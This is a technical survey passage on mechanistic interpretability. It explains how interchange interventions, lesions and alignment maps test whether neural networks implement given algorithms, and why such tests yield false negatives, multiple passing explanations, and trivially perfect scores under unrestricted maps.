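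The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with the earlier findings and suggests that an account of Pythia-160M's behaviour on this task would also hold for Pythia-2.8B. However, Pythia-160M was unusually close to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. The families also differ in training data and design, which could make their internal states less alike even if the models used the same algorithm. The permutation experiment controls for this better because it varied the architecture within each program.

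Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each language model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. This is a resampled lesion, and it depends on having correctly judged those heads irrelevant. A dormant backup can look irrelevant while the main heads are working. The procedure would then treat a network with a backup and one without it as implementations of the same interpretation, though they would respond differently to further damage. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the changes a researcher permits when making variants determine the level of detail at which the method compares interpretations.

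They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word and identifying parts of speech. The congruity was 0.48 over all words and higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend more on syntax. But the average congruity between two different sorting programs was only slightly lower than 0.48, so a middling score is hard to interpret by itself.

#### What similar states can establish

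The theory explains part of this difficulty. Let D be the distance between two interpretations and R the distance between the networks' representations, as measured by the linear maps. Under several assumptions about how the representations summarise the networks, Sun and Toneva prove two bounds:

D ≤ κ1 + κ2 + R + e

D ≥ (R − e′) / (L + 1)

Here κ1 and κ2 are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation, L limits how sharply the representations can change when the circuit changes, and e and e′ collect the approximation errors. Under the second bound, very different representations rule out equivalent interpretations if L and the errors are small. The first bound is less helpful for the opposite conclusion because a coarse interpretation allows many dissimilar implementations. This makes κ1 and κ2 large, so D could be large even when R is zero.

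### One addition mechanism for months and numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network fixed and varies the task. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from 2024, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama represents the months in a circle, so it might move six steps around it. Or it might treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 into February.

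They used DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, learning the rotations separately for each task. In all four tasks, the model combined the two inputs in the same block of neurons in layer 18. For the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping either input gave an IIA above 0.95 just before that block. Just after the block, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the score for the answer rose to 1.00 after layer 18.

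Swaps between tasks could distinguish the two hypotheses. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant coordinates from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". At layer 18, transfers from addition succeeded at least 40% of the time in each of the three other tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When the researchers instead copied from month questions into addition problems, two questions whose answer was September produced different numbers if one sum was 9 and the other 21. A mechanism that only moved around a twelve-month circle would have treated those two sums as the same.

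The model gave the expected number in over 60% of these reverse transfers, if we count an error in which it added 100 and answered 114 instead of 14. No rotation was trained on swaps between tasks, so the search is a less likely explanation for this success than for a high IIA within one task.

Feucht and colleagues also lesioned 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to the coordinates DAS had found for sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the block lowered it only to 86%. The lesions confirm that the neurons matter, but they couldn't have shown whether the model adds ordinary numbers or moves around a circle, because damage to either mechanism would cause errors. The two methods also weren't independent, since the interchange results had determined which neurons to lesion. These results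 all come from one network, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models use the same mechanism.

### The missing comparison

Few researchers have run lesions and interchange interventions side by side on many networks whose algorithms they know. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from experiments on small transformers and Pythia-70m, that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. It therefore predicts that tools that work on activations should transfer between seeds better than component ablations, once the researcher corrects for the rotation. A side-by-side experiment could test this prediction.

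*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, comes closest to a direct comparison. It covers GPT-2 and versions of Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and one of its tracks tests how well different ablations find the connections that matter for a task. Ablations that used values from a contrasting input generally did better than mean ablations. But the benchmark also uses contrasting inputs to score the resulting circuits, which favours the first kind of ablation.

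Only one network in that track had a circuit known in advance, and there the order was reversed for one widely used method. It scored 0.78 at identifying the true connections when using means and 0.73 when using contrasting inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only one network, the difference could easily be due to chance. The track also tests only how well methods find the connections that matter, while a separate track uses interchange interventions to locate variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear methods in a later competition on that second track, but these methods also make the test more permissive.

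Sun and Toneva's 600 permutation networks provide the large sample that *MIB* lacks, and researchers could lesion corresponding parts of each one. A fair comparison of lesions and interchange interventions would still need a second set of networks, because the first set learned its algorithms through interchange training. Transformers compiled directly from programs would work, since their algorithms are known without running either test.

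## Why can a network fail the test for a variable it uses?

A network may fail the interchange test because it never computes the variable. Network 4 is a true negative of this kind, since its hidden states can be identical for two inputs with different values of B1. But a network can also compute a variable and rely on it, yet still fail because the swap doesn't match how the network represents it. These false negatives have several causes, and we can't tell which one applies from a low score alone.

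### Variables in several places

The simplest false negative is the one-copy swap in network 2, which scored 75% because the other copy kept its old value. In a language model, the parts that carry a variable may be in different layers or at different positions in the text.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for where OLMo-2, a family of open language models, stores an instruction such as "state whether or not it can fly". They recorded the model's state at the end of the instruction. Then they replaced the instruction with a filler symbol, kept the question, and inserted the recorded state at the symbol. Inserting it at one layer helped much less than inserting it at two, such as layers 3 and 7. For every model and task, using two layers raised the correct answer's rank by more than the sum of their separate effects.

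The AND-gate version of network 2, which needs a match in both copies, behaves the same way. A researcher who tests one copy at a time will therefore underestimate the role of each.

Positions in the text raise the same problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the state at each word also encodes all the words before it. The paper tests this with edits such as moving "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". Over 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as predicted 90% of the time on average. A swap at one word's position would leave the information about that word at later positions unchanged, although this matters only if the model uses that information.

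### Codes that a linear swap cannot separate

Suppose that network 1 passes its two variables through a single unit:

m = 2u + v

The unit's value, m, is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the correct answer is 1 when m is 0 or 3. Later units can distinguish these two values from 1 and 2 because they are further from 1.5. So the network still solves the task, and m determines both B1 and B2. But swapping m replaces both variables, which gives an IIA of 50% for B1. No linear map helps, because the layer has only one coordinate. To change B1 alone, a researcher has to decode m into u and v, replace u, and recompute m.

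Some trained networks use a code like this. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. They first used a version of DAS to look for a separate linear subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring positions. Both searches failed in the smallest networks, so they examined the gates that control how much of each new input enters the state. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested that the state is a sum of symbol vectors at shrinking scales:

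h ≈ s1 e(i1) + s2 e(i2) + s3 e(i3) + …

Here i1 is the first symbol, e(i1) is its vector, and s1 is the scale for the first position. A symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs, and only its magnitude indicates the position. The network outputs the strongest symbol, receives it back as input, subtracts it from the state, and can then read the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

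They replaced the symbol at position j by adding s_j (e(new) − e(old)) to the state, and they show that this is equivalent to an interchange intervention on the onion code. The table gives the share of interventions after which the network produced the whole predicted sequence.

| Hidden units | Linear, single positions | Linear, neighbouring pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
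| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Networks of the two smallest sizes repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they must have stored the symbols somewhere. They may use the onion code to save space, since it needs only 30 directions, whereas giving each combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 270. The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success doesn't rule out a linear code. The evidence that the small networks use a purely nonlinear code is that the linear searches failed in them.

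Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested the onion code in an LSTM trained to repeat English words. The vector for each speech sound again shrank at later positions, but it also rotated, so they call the code a spiral. They edited the state to replace one sound in a word. Linear subspace swaps succeeded at most 23% of the time. The onion edit succeeded 90% of the time when the target was a real word and 63% when it was an invented one, compared with 93% and 72% for the spiral edit. A nearly correct description of the code can therefore give a middling score, though this result comes from one network.

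It is less clear whether large language models use such codes. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a candidate in two such models, where a nonlinear map gave much more control than a linear map trained the same way. This result isn't conclusive, because a flexible map can do part of the computation itself.

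A linear swap can work even when a network's states lie along a curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Its states for different numbers lay along a curve, but swapping a single direction significantly affected which number it chose. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a curve that represents a character count and lies almost entirely within six dimensions. A linear swap could capture that curve by replacing all six coordinates together.

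### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network may use a variable on some inputs and not on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test which quantities each layer held. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and at layer 11 only the total remained. In between, X + Y and Z scored better than the other partial quantities, but neither scored perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a single layer can be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

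They therefore divided the inputs among several high-level models. For each model and each pair of inputs, they swapped the variable in both directions and recorded whether neither, one or both swaps worked. A greedy search then looked for the largest set of inputs on which some model reached a chosen IIA, assigned the set to that model, and repeated the process on the rest. Any leftover inputs went to a trivial model that adds all three numbers in one step. This model always scores perfectly because it has no intermediate steps to test.

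The method must balance coverage, the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial models, against faithfulness, measured by IIA. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100%, individual models in one comparison covered at most 50% of inputs, while their combination covered 75%. In another comparison, each model covered less than 50% alone, and their combination covered 88%. When they required only 80%, every model, individual or combined, covered all the inputs. With a lenient threshold, a hypothesis that fits only some inputs can therefore appear to fit all of them.

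This search chooses inputs after seeing which swaps succeeded, so chance may account for some of the coverage. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this by training a classifier to predict where a hypothesis will hold on new inputs. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap in both directions, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last, and failed mainly for those in the middle. A classifier given only the statement's position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%.

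### Searches that stop at a poor solution

DAS improves its map in small steps, so it can settle on a poor map even when a better one exists. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues, even with multi-layer invertible networks, had trouble learning some nonlinear alignments that they had already proved to exist.

One safeguard is to try the search on a network where it should succeed. Csordás and colleagues ran DAS on equally small networks that did not receive their own output as input, and it found linear codes, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the zeros in their table. Pîslar and colleagues got similar results with subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, so the partial scores probably didn't come from choosing too few dimensions.

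Even a careful experiment can leave it unclear why patching a variable has little effect. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), patching a magnitude direction at layer 5 affected a model's comparisons about four times as much as patching a random direction. Late layers also represented magnitude in an orderly way, but patching them had little effect. The paper concludes that the comparison does not use those late representations, but acknowledges that late layers might read magnitude nonlinearly or from several subspaces, in which case the result would be a false negative.

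### What an IIA of 85% can mean

Consider a version of the same/different task with many possible objects, in which each pair is equally likely to match or differ. A researcher swaps B1 and gets an IIA of 85%. At least three situations would produce that score:

| Situation | When the swap fails | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The network misjudges 15% of first pairs | The source contains such a pair | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
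| The network bypasses B1 on 30% of inputs | The base is such an input, and B1 should change | 1 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85 |
| The swap leaves part of B1 behind, and the old value wins in 30% of cases where B1 should change | Any of those cases | 1 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85 |

In the first row, the network's algorithm is slightly wrong, and its ordinary accuracy is also 85% if it always judges the second pair correctly. Geiger and colleagues discuss how to describe such a network. Strictly, it implements a modified algorithm that includes its mistakes. But a researcher may prefer the original algorithm, because it is simpler and lets them say that the network misrepresents certain pairs.

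In the second and third rows, the network solves the task perfectly. In the second row, the failures cluster on particular base inputs, which the methods of Pîslar and Li can identify. In the third, also swapping the missing part would raise the score.

A model's own errors also lowered its score in an early large-scale test. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reports a best IIA of 0.86 for Alpaca, a language model that had to judge whether a price lay between two bounds. The score was higher on inputs that Alpaca answered correctly. It fell on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong but stayed well above zero, and mostly the same parts of the network scored best. Alpaca may therefore have used the same mechanism even when it answered wrongly.

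The 85% also includes many swaps that should change nothing. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines it, IIA averages over all pairs of base and source, including those where the variable has the same value in both. We can separate the two kinds of case:

IIA = qk + (1 − q)c

Here q is the share of swaps for which the high-level model predicts the base's ordinary answer, k is the share of those swaps in which the network gives that answer, and c is the share of the remaining swaps that produce the predicted change. On the same/different task, q is 0.5, so a network that solves the task scores 50% even if the swaps do nothing. In the last two rows of the table, k is 1, so an IIA of 85% means only 70% of the required changes occurred.

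The correction depends on the variable. Two inputs often share the same value of a two-valued variable by chance, such as the carry in two-digit addition. But if X and Y are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, two inputs have the same X + Y only 6.7% of the time. If k is again 1, an IIA of 85% for that sum would mean that about 84% of the required changes occurred.

Selecting inputs can make the base rate much higher. Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B meant to carry the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% when the base and source cities were both English-speaking or both Spanish-speaking. In those cases the language is the same, so the swap should leave the answer unchanged. The 98% therefore shows that the swap rarely disrupts the answer, but not that the subspace carries language.

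Replacing IIA with a graded score introduces a different problem, because the score can show an effect even when the model's answer doesn't change. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) gives the example of an intervention that lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.505 to 0.5025. This halves the correct answer's lead over the only alternative, so a graded score would show an effect of about 50%.

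### Approximate abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction can also measure how far a model falls short of an exact match. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern argue that most scientific models are only approximately right about the systems they describe. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. Instead of requiring the two routes from a network intervention to a high-level state to end in the same place, they measure the distance between the endpoints:

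error(i) = d(τ(Run(L under i)), Run(H under ω(i)))

The function d measures the distance between two high-level states. A researcher can report the largest error over all interventions or the average error, weighted by how likely each intervention is. If the error is 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they don't, and every interchange intervention has equal weight, the average error is 1 − IIA. An IIA of 85% then means an average error of 0.15 but a largest error of 1, because at least one intervention failed.

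Other measures extend this to models that involve chance. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) compares the probability distributions at the ends of the two routes and takes the greatest distance between them. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) averages the error over environments as well as interventions.

None of these errors measures how much the high-level model explains. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) describes a model with only one possible state, which has a low error but carries no information. Pîslar and colleagues' trivial addition model has the same defect. Their coverage measure guards against it by counting only the inputs that a more specific model explains.

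## Can several alignments pass for one network?

A perfect IIA shows that one alignment works, but other alignments may work equally well. A network can match one algorithm at several places, and it can also match several algorithms. Some of these alternatives are compatible descriptions of one process, while others contradict each other about what the network does.

### Harmless alternatives and real conflicts

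Network 1 has several alignments for one algorithm, because we can assign B1 either to h1 and h2 or to u, and B2 either to h3 and h4 or to v. Either choice for B1 works with either choice for B2, which gives four alignments with an IIA of 100%. These don't conflict, because they place the variables at successive stages of the same computation.

Inert units increase the number of passing alignments without adding information. Suppose network 1 has an extra unit that no later unit receives input from. We can put it in B1's group, put it in B2's group or leave it out, and each swap will give the same result whichever we choose. One such unit turns the four alignments into 12, and ten would turn them into 236,196. Researchers therefore often count only minimal alignments, which would fail if any unit were removed from them.

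Descriptions can also differ in detail. Network 1 matches the high-level model with both equality variables, B1 and B2. It also matches a coarser model that has only B1 and computes the rest in the final step. Both models are correct, since the coarser one just leaves out B2. Sun and Toneva fix a level of detail before comparing algorithms, because they found that defining equivalence without one leads to pathological results.

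For a real conflict, consider a network 5 that copies the four bits into hidden units p1 to p4 and adds them up:

t = p1 + p2 + p3 + p4

y = ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(t − 2) − 2 ReLU(t − 3)

For totals from 0 to 4, y is 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. As in the earlier networks, the answer is 1 when y is zero and 0 when y is positive. Network 5 therefore answers 1 for even totals and 0 for odd ones, which is correct on all sixteen inputs. It counts ones and never compares two bits. But swapping p1 and p2 gives an IIA of 100% for [a1 = a2], as does swapping p1 and p3 for [a1 = a3], and p1 and p4 for [a1 = a4]. The rule against swapping input units doesn't exclude these swaps, because the copies are hidden units.

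The three algorithms agree on every input made of bits, but not on other numbers. For the input 0,0,1,2, the algorithm that compares a1 with a2 and a3 with a4 finds one match and one difference, so it answers 0. The other two algorithms find two differences, so they answer 1. For 0,0,0,2, all three find one match and one difference, so they answer 0. But the total is 2, so y is zero and the network answers 1. All three algorithms therefore passed the interchange test on sixteen inputs even though they disagree with one another on other inputs and each is wrong about this network.

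### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three co-workers measured how common such alternatives are in trained networks. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, with only 18 connections in total. It learns XOR, which is 1 when its two input bits differ.

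They searched for explanations in two ways. One began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when a researcher deletes everything else. They found 85 perfect circuits, then listed the ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

The other search began with an algorithm and used IIA to test which units could hold its variables. Two candidate algorithms produced 159 perfect minimal mappings (here called alignments). Because the mappings are minimal, inert units can't explain this number. At least one of the two algorithms must have 80 or more mappings, which means that much of the variety is in where an algorithm is located.

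Some of the alternatives are the same explanation with different labels. In one example, two formulas use the same units and differ only in which value each activation stands for. A unit that is active only when both bits are 1 can stand for "both" or, with its values reversed, for "not both". Networks 1 and 3 differ in a similar way. The totals show that the criteria don't single out one explanation, but there are fewer conflicting explanations than the totals suggest.

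As the width of the layers rose from two units to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that additional tasks constrain the possible mappings.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports similar patterns in a follow-up on small networks trained on logic tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, where fewer connections matter, were only weakly related to uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks tended to have a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits.

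Méloux and colleagues also examined a network trained to classify images of handwritten digits. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone, so the problem isn't limited to logic tasks.

### Deletion and interchange as filters

In the XOR network, the circuits had to pass a deletion test and the mappings had to pass an interchange test, so the two tests can be compared on one network. Neither test singled out one explanation. There were fewer mappings, but the search for them covered only two algorithms, while the other search covered every consistent choice of logic gates for 85 circuits. The smaller number therefore doesn't show that the interchange test is more selective.

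*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison. An input bit X has two copies, A and B, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1, as in network 2. The candidate circuits contain A, B, both or neither.

If a researcher sets everything outside a circuit to 0, the circuit gives the right answers whether it includes A, B or both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both, but still leaves the one with only A and the one with only B. The two copies play identical roles, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

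Now suppose that X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the value it has on the other input. The full network outputs 1. The circuit with only B doesn't include A, so it wrongly predicts that the output will stay at 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both copies.

If at least one candidate alignment gets every test exactly right, adding more interventions can eliminate candidates but never add new ones. How many it eliminates depends on the network. In network 5, every swap that tests one of the three pairings succeeds, so more swaps of the same kind on the same inputs eliminate nothing. In a large network, researchers may also not know which interventions would distinguish two redundant pathways.

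Deletion can also produce many rival explanations for information that none of the parts carries. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, then selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Each question had between 15 and 306 minimal subsets that produced at least half of this effect, and for eight questions some of these subsets shared no neurons.

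But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed the preference by at most about 1%. This is another case where the activations were high but nearly constant across questions, so zeroing had removed a steady signal that the answer depended on. A researcher who relied on zeroing could have argued about which subset stores the fact that Paris is a capital, although there was no evidence that any of them did.

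### Do large networks have the same problem?

These results come from tiny networks, which may not represent large ones, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used an optimiser to choose which connections between components to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. On the name task, the two searches found circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both circuits were 100% accurate with everything else set to zero, although they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

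When Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and still found good alternatives after ruling out any one of the three. They conclude that non-uniqueness is part of how the model normally works and doesn't depend on backups that switch on after damage.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Setting about 96% of the connections to zero puts the model in a very unusual state, and the optimiser had more than 32,000 connections to choose from. Connections that can perform the task alone may not be the ones that perform it in the intact model. The results do show that deleting connections while keeping accuracy high doesn't identify a unique circuit in a pretrained language model.

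Different circuits can still belong to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the words were and ran the search three times per condition.

Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections for common and rare words, but they conclude that the search had picked different members of a family of equivalent circuits. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also worked, so the internal states were interchangeable.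 To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the methods detected the difference.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less agreement in GPT-2 small. He analysed the name task with 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the kind of ablation and the measure of success, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. About 48% of these circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers. The circuits' behaviour also agreed hardly more than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so they were not just different selections from one family.

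Circuit size explained much of the disagreement about layers, but circuits of the same size still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods had found something real, but their answer depended heavily on the researcher's settings. Some of the disagreement may also come from looking for one main location, because the name task involves both earlier heads that detect the repeated name and later heads that produce the other name.

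A demanding interchange test can sometimes give a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed only in random seed. They used 2,048 pairs of prompts for the name task and looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer from one prompt to the other. They checked every pair of the 144 heads in the five models, and exactly one pair worked in each. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that worked had three heads.

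This uniqueness applies only to the smallest set and depends on the required success rate. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. It also applies only to which heads carry the answer, and several algorithms could produce that answer earlier in the model. But it does show that uniqueness is possible, even in a network with more than a hundred million parameters.

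In a second experiment, Yavuz found that smaller parts often have more alternatives. He used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. He replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question whose answer was Simba. Across three small language models, this kind of swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce this effect alone.

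These groups may be parts of a single signal. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so if all 12 together push the answer more than twice as far as necessary, two separate halves can each be enough. This would also explain why alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model initially had a small preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where that preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is tentative.

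### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In their slides for *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and his co-workers suggest that researchers can either change the criteria or stop expecting a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters if the aim is to understand what a network really does, but less if it is to predict or control the network's behaviour. On this pragmatic view, two explanations that work equally well for the purpose are both acceptable.

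Network 5 shows a limit of this reply. Any of the three pairings is good enough to control the network's answers to the sixteen inputs, because every swap has the predicted effect. But someone who used the same explanations to predict its answer to 0,0,0,2 would be wrong. An explanation's success for one purpose is therefore a weak reason to rely on it for another.

Some practical purposes also require agreement between researchers. Mahale's example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Two competent analysts should then reach compatible conclusions about the same system. He proposed that at least 80% of reasonable analyses should support the same statement. In his main comparison, only 41% supported the most common statement.

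Preferring simpler explanations reduces the number of candidates, but it gives no reason to pick between two equally simple ones, such as the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily. Its argument also applies to researchers who believe that each network has one true algorithm, since they need evidence that singles it out.

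Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter form of abstraction, which accounts for every state of the network, might help, but the effect depends on what "accounts for" means. Requiring every hidden copy in network 5 to belong to some variable would rule out none of the three pairings, because each already uses all four copies. Requiring each value of a variable to correspond to exactly one state would rule out all three, because p1 and p2 can represent a match as either (0, 0) or (1, 1).

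In network 1, however, the same requirement would also reject h1 and h2 as the place that holds B1, because they can represent a difference as either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Only u would pass, even though h1 and h2 also hold B1. Relaxing the criteria, for example by allowing unrestricted alignment maps, lets more alignments pass.

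## Does every network match every algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted?

Nearly every network matches every algorithm if it solves the task and its layers keep all inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues proved this for alignment maps that can be any invertible function. Such a map can store the answer an algorithm would give after every possible swap, so perfect interchange intervention accuracy may come from the map and not from the network.

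### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that for any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%.

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never leave a layer in the same state.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, the layer has some state that leads to it without a tie.
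4. The order of computation is compatible. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and every layer has a unit to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Many networks come close to meeting these conditions. Texts and digital images are countable. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in a language model whose final layer is too small to make every item in its vocabulary the top choice, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

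### Why it holds

Network 5, which adds up four copied bits, is small enough to show how the proof works. Its later layers keep only the total, but its first hidden layer holds all four bits, and the example swaps values only in that layer. Suppose we want a single coordinate of that layer to behave like B1.

1. Number the sixteen inputs from 0 to 15 by reading their bits as a binary number. Let the map code each layer state as four copies of its input's number. The base 0,0,1,1 becomes (3, 3, 3, 3) and the source 1,0,0,1 becomes (9, 9, 9, 9).
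2. Assign B1 to the first coordinate. This coordinate identifies the whole input, so it certainly determines B1.
3. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (9, 3, 3, 3). No input has this code, so we are still free to choose which layer state it stands for.
4. The mixed code identifies both the source and the base, so we can look up the algorithm's prediction, which is 0. We then choose a state that makes the network answer 0, such as (0.5, 0, 0, 0). Its total is 0.5, so y is positive.

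There are 240 mixed codes, one for each combination of two different inputs. Treating them all this way gives B1 an IIA of 100%.

We can also test the algorithm that compares a1 with a3 and a2 with a4. The source's a1 and a3 differ, and so do the base's a2 and a4, so this algorithm predicts 1 for the same swap. We only have to let (9, 3, 3, 3) stand for a different state, such as (−1, 0, 0, 0), which makes y zero. The same coordinate now appears to encode [a1 = a3], although the network hasn't changed. Any other algorithm for the task would only need a different list of 240 states.

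The general proof follows the same plan. It works even for an infinite list of inputs because there are more real numbers than items on any list, so each coordinate can give every state its own number. There are always unused states, because a small change to a state that clearly leads to one output doesn't alter that output. The spare unit records the base input, which later layers need if the algorithm has further variables.

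Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. Building the map requires knowing exactly what the algorithm predicts and how the network responds to every state. The network only needs to have a distinct state for each input and be able to produce each output.

The proof needs the fifth assumption only for runs in which the swap changes nothing, because the map determines the answer in every other run. In the example, the base and the source are identical in only 16 of the 256 combinations. If we reversed all of network 5's answers, it would fail on every input, but a suitable map would still give it an IIA of 94%.

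### Where it does not hold

Network 4 violates the second assumption because its first hidden layer records only how a1 differs from a3 and how a2 differs from a4. This limits what even an unrestricted map could achieve there. The layer's state determines whether a1 equals a2, and whether a3 equals a4, for only four of the sixteen inputs, those in which a1 differs from a3 and a2 differs from a4.

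The two states therefore determine the prediction in only 16 of the 256 combinations, those where both the source and the base are among those four inputs. In the other 240, the states are equally compatible with answers of 0 and 1, so no map can give the right answer in more than half of them. The highest possible IIA for B1 is 136 out of 256, or 53%. One layer later, where only u and v remain, the maximum is 50%.

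Trained networks can nearly discard information. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through a network trained on the same/different task, and no two inputs produced the same hidden state. But in the third layer, the closest two states for inputs with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two for inputs with different answers were about 0.09 apart. For the raw inputs, these distances were about 0.09 and 0.17. A map that separates such close states may exist, but gradient descent may have trouble finding it.

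### Can training find such maps?

The theorem shows only that a map exists. To test whether one could be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps on some swaps and measured IIA on others. These maps had removed the drop in IIA in the later layers of trained same/different networks. They also worked on networks with random weights, which had never learned to compare anything. With the most flexible map, the IIA for the model with both equalities exceeded 80% in the first hidden layer.

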